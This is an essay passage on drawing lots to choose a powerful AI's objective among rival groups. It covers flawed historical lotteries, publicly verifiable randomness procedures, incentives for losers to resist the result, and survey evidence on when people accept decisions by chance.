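People can accept losing only if they believe the draw was honest. The US military draft lottery of 1 December 1969 shows how easily officials can accidentally spoil a draw.

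During the Vietnam War, officials put 366 birth dates into capsules and drew them one by one to decide which young men to call up first. The government later called up men with the first 195 dates, according to LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*.

In *Randomization and Social Affairs*, Fienberg (1971) reproduced a newspaper account of the preparations. Two officers put the January capsules into a box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They added the February capsules and pushed those into the January ones, then did the same for each later month. The January capsules went through eleven rounds of mixing and the December capsules only one. One officer shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. Before the draw, officials poured the capsules into a deep bowl and didn't stir them. The people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

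In a fair draw, each month's average position would be close to 183.5. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported two weeks later that the average was 225.8 for March and 121.5 for December, so men born in December were much more likely to go early. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, divided the dates into halves:

| Birthday | Among the first 183 dates drawn | Among the last 183 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the year | 74 | 109 |
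| Second half of the year | 109 | 74 |

A fair draw would produce a split this uneven less than once in 2,000 draws. By early January, statisticians and politicians were challenging the lottery, and a federal judge in Wisconsin had agreed to hear a test case (Rosenbaum 1970, *New York Times*).

In the 1940 draft lottery, assistants emptied numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought was too short. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. The director of the draft admitted the problem in a report to the president, but Fienberg found that his successors hadn't learned from it by the time of the 1969 lottery. After problems with the 1969 lottery, officials used a more complicated method the following year, and Starr found no sign of bias in that draw.

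Statisticians could detect the bad mixing because the lottery put 366 dates in order. A draw over an AI's objective would produce only one winner. If somebody rigged a 60:40 draw so that B won, no later analysis of the result could distinguish it from a fair draw that B had a 40 per cent chance of winning. The evidence of fairness therefore has to come from the procedure.

### A draw that anyone can check

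The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a procedure of this kind. Each year it picks ten people at random from a pool of volunteers to nominate its leaders. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes the steps, which would carry over to an AI draw as follows:

1. Publish a numbered list of ticket holders, early enough to settle disputes about who belongs on it, and then freeze it.
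2. Publish the exact formula for picking the winner, and name the future events that will supply the random numbers, such as a government lottery on a certain date.
3. When the numbers come out, publish them with the full calculation, so that anyone can repeat it.
4. Set a deadline for complaints, after which the result is final.

The formula feeds the random numbers into a hash function, which turns any input into a large number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The organisers divide this number by the number of tickets and add one to the remainder to get the winning ticket number. Suppose the larger group holds tickets 1 to 60 out of 100 and the hash is 4,738. The remainder is 38, so ticket 39 wins and the AI gets objective A.

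Adding or removing one name after publication changes the divisor and probably the winner, so Eastlake advises leaving doubtful names on the list and passing over them if they come up. The last source of random numbers must be hard to influence. Suppose all the other numbers are known, and someone in the smaller group can move a share price to any of five values. They can compute the winner for each value before choosing one, and the chance that at least one value produces a winner who favours B is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent.

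A very large pool needs more randomness than a single lottery provides. Eastlake (2024), in a draft revision with the same title, estimates that one drawing of a big US lottery provides about 30 bits of randomness, or roughly a billion possible results. If all eight billion people held tickets, a draw based on one such lottery would leave at least 86 per cent of the tickets with no chance of winning, but two lotteries would provide enough randomness.

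The revision also deals with winners who decline. If the whole order of names is public, a winner knows who is next in line, and so could sell that person the place or be threatened into giving it up. The remedy is to draw again from the remaining names with fresh randomness. Random dictatorship can avoid the problem because the ballots are already in, so the winner has nothing to accept or refuse.

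Public "randomness beacons" are another source of numbers. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes one that depends on three parties. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures pairs of entangled photons, and nobody can predict the results. The University of Colorado processes the data with a method it published beforehand. The method also needs a final input from the third party, an outside service that releases it only after the data are fixed. Each party keeps a public record that includes fingerprints of the others' records, so they would notice if one of them rewrote its own. In its first 40 days, the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, producing 512 random bits each time. NIST suggests using it for jury selection and public lotteries.

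The beacon is strong evidence that nobody knew the numbers in advance, but it doesn't rule out a rigged list of tickets. Rivals of the United States might also hesitate to rely on equipment in Colorado to set an AI's objective, even if the mathematics is sound.

### A number from everyone

*Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin* (Walsh, 2023) proposes a method that requires much less trust. Walsh had helped to update a system for matching donated organs to patients, and the organisers insisted on a rule that did not involve chance so that they could audit it. They had reason to worry about trust, because organ donations in Germany fell by around 30 per cent in a year after doctors there were caught falsifying patients' records to move them up the waiting list.

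Walsh's version of random dictatorship works like this:

1. Each of n people submits the name of their favourite option and a whole number from 0 to n − 1.
2. The organisers add up the numbers, divide by n and keep the remainder, which mathematicians call the sum modulo n.
3. If the remainder is j, person j + 1 on the list wins, and the group adopts that person's favourite.

Suppose five people submit 3, 1, 4, 0 and 2. The total is 10, the remainder is 0, and the first person wins.

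Anyone who distrusts everyone else can make this draw fair by choosing a number at random and keeping it secret. Whatever the other numbers add up to, each of that person's five choices leads to a different winner, so if the choices are equally likely, the winners are too. If at least two people choose randomly, nobody can improve their chances by changing their own number, because somebody else is still choosing randomly.

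However, the rule is no longer strategyproof. If the third person in the example learns that the other four numbers add up to 6, they can submit 1. The total becomes 7, the remainder is 2, and they win. Walsh points out that people can gain only by choosing their number strategically. They still have no reason to lie about their favourite option, as under ordinary random dictatorship.

Everyone therefore has to choose a number before seeing anyone else's. They could, for example, each publish a hash of their number combined with secret random text, then reveal the numbers once everyone has published. But the last person to reveal could still influence the draw by withholding their number. Suppose the rules count a missing number as zero, and the last person belongs to the smaller group. They can work out the winner with and without their number and choose the result they prefer, which raises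 B's chance from 40 per cent to 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. The rules need a penalty for withholding, or a way for others to open the sealed number.

This method looks better than a beacon for a draw between a few rival states or companies, since each can supply its own randomness and none has to trust another's equipment. In a draw among millions of people, most would have to rely on somebody they trust to supply randomness for them.

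### Keeping to the result

The two rivals from the earlier example each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a conflict, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.2. Before a fair coin toss, each prefers the toss, worth 0.5, to a conflict, worth 0.3. Afterwards, the loser can accept the result and get 0, or fight and get 0.3. If the toss has changed nothing else, the loser should fight. Both sides can foresee this, so the toss is worth only 0.3 to each of them from the start, and they gain nothing by holding it.

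A loser might instead demand a second draw, like the son in Machina's story. The experiments by Andreoni and colleagues suggest that some people would make this demand sincerely.

The winner's incentives change too. In the full compromise profile, both groups prefer C, worth 0.9, to the draw. Once A has won, the larger group would lose 0.1 by adopting C and get nothing in return. It might still offer C to avoid a fight, but then the threat of conflict would decide the outcome instead of the draw. The better the organisers enforce the result, the less reason the winner has to compromise, so the groups have to agree on any compromise before the draw.

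Powerful AI makes the loser's decision urgent. The loser may have an even chance in a conflict on the day of the draw and almost none once the winner's AI is running. Powell analysed a similar problem, in which two states repeatedly divide some territory and can't bind themselves to future divisions. Let d be the share of the territory's value that war destroys, and let Δ be the coming rise in one state's chance of winning. If both states are patient, the other state prefers to attack at once when

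Δ × (1 − d) > d.

With d = 0.2, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A rise from an even chance to near-certain victory is almost 50 points, so the dangerous period is between the draw and the launch.

There are a few ways to make defeat easier to accept or harder to resist:

- Penalties. If fighting after the draw cost the loser more than an extra 0.3, it would no longer pay. Each side could deposit something valuable with a third party, who would keep it if that side resisted. This needs a third party that both sides trust and neither can overpower.
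- A guaranteed minimum. If every objective on the ballot gave the losers something they valued at more than 0.3, and they would forfeit it by fighting, they would do better to accept. The winner pays for this protection, but each side needs it if it loses.
- No gap. The rivals could build one AI together, give up their separate means of controlling it, and only then hold the draw, with the AI carrying out whichever objective won. The loser would have no chance to intervene and the winner no need to defend the result.

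The third approach comes closest to solving the problem, but both sides would have to verify beforehand that the AI would pursue either objective faithfully and resist later attempts to change it. Current training methods can't provide that assurance. Mistakes in training would also be permanent, because nobody could change the AI to correct them. If each side instead keeps a key that can stop the AI, they can correct mistakes together, but the loser can also block the result.

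A guaranteed minimum seems the most practical of these because it reduces both the harm from losing and the temptation to resist. But a winner could still break the promise later, just as the first group could try to keep control when groups take turns.

### What people think of deciding by chance

Even with good enforcement, a draw that most people consider illegitimate is unlikely to last. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments on when people accept a coin toss, mostly with students in the Netherlands. In one, 119 students read about two car crash victims and a hospital with room for only one in intensive care. The older victim was innocent, and the younger one had caused the crash but had longer to live. Some students judged which victim had the stronger case. Others chose between saving the older victim, saving the younger one and tossing a coin. The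 researchers used the same design for other decisions.

| Decision | Judged the two cases equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| Who gets intensive care, when asked what is fair | 76% | 36% |
| Who gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

People were happy to toss a coin to decide on an evening out, but most rejected a coin toss when lives were at stake, even though most people in the comparison group thought neither side had a stronger case. Making the two victims almost identical made little difference. People who saw only that version rated the coin toss 3.0 out of 10 for acceptability, compared with 3.3 among people who saw only the original.

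Some changes to the story did make people more favourable to the coin. Support rose from 23 to 48 per cent when the story stressed that the two doctors in charge would not give way. The coin's average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 when the doctor choosing who got the kidney was related to one of the patients. Both conditions would probably hold for a draw over an AI's objective, where the groups' disagreements are entrenched and the developer has a stake in the result. Even under these conditions, though, support reached only about the halfway point.

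Wording mattered even more. In another version of the crash story, 30 per cent of participants would "toss a coin", 67 per cent would use "a random device" and 78 per cent would give both victims "an equal chance". A designer who asks people whether everyone should have an equal chance could therefore get a misleading answer. The poll should describe the actual draw and what would happen to the losers.

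These were students reacting to imaginary emergencies, but a survey about a real public decision found similar reluctance. In 1997 Felix Oberholzer-Gee, Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey asked a large representative sample in Switzerland how to choose a site for nuclear waste. Keren and Teigen report that only 26 per cent found a lottery acceptable, fewer than accepted negotiation or a decision by foreign experts. Siting nuclear waste is perhaps the closest parallel to drawing lots for an AI's objective, since the decision is lasting and some community has to lose. People seem more open to chance when the stakes are small and the lottery leaves room for compromise, as in the MaxParC experiment on dividing money.

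Institutions show a similar pattern. Italy won its semi-final at the 1968 European football championship on a coin toss, and dislike of this result led to penalty shoot-outs. A judge in New York was censured for tossing a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence. The Netherlands used a weighted lottery for medical school places for decades, abolished it in 2017, and has let universities use lotteries again since 2023. Other lotteries have lasted. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) lists jury selection, draft lotteries and the allocation of shares in oversubscribed companies among activities that depend on trustworthy randomness.

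Most lotteries that last share out places, duties or goods among people with similar claims. A jury drawn by lot still has to hear the evidence and argue about the verdict. Drawing an AI's objective is closer to drawing the verdict, which people objected to when the judge did it. Gibbard thought that the rules his theorem identified, including random dictatorship, were badly unsuited to community decisions.

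There is little direct evidence about AI. Researchers asked 1,000 people in the United States how to choose the instructions for a powerful AI. The most popular option was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and pick the best one for society. Letting the company that built the AI decide was very unpopular. The other options were to ask a wide range of people, to follow the users' values, or to follow what the users would want after long reflection. None of the five options was a lottery, so public support for drawing an AI's objective appears to be untested.

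Keren and Teigen also did not ask whether people would abide by a draw they had lost, which matters more here than whether they would have chosen one. A designer could test this cheaply by entering volunteers in a draw over something they care about, such as which charity receives a large donation, and then offering the losers the chance to pay for a second draw. If many of them paid, the designer should expect much stronger resistance when the draw sets an AI's objective.
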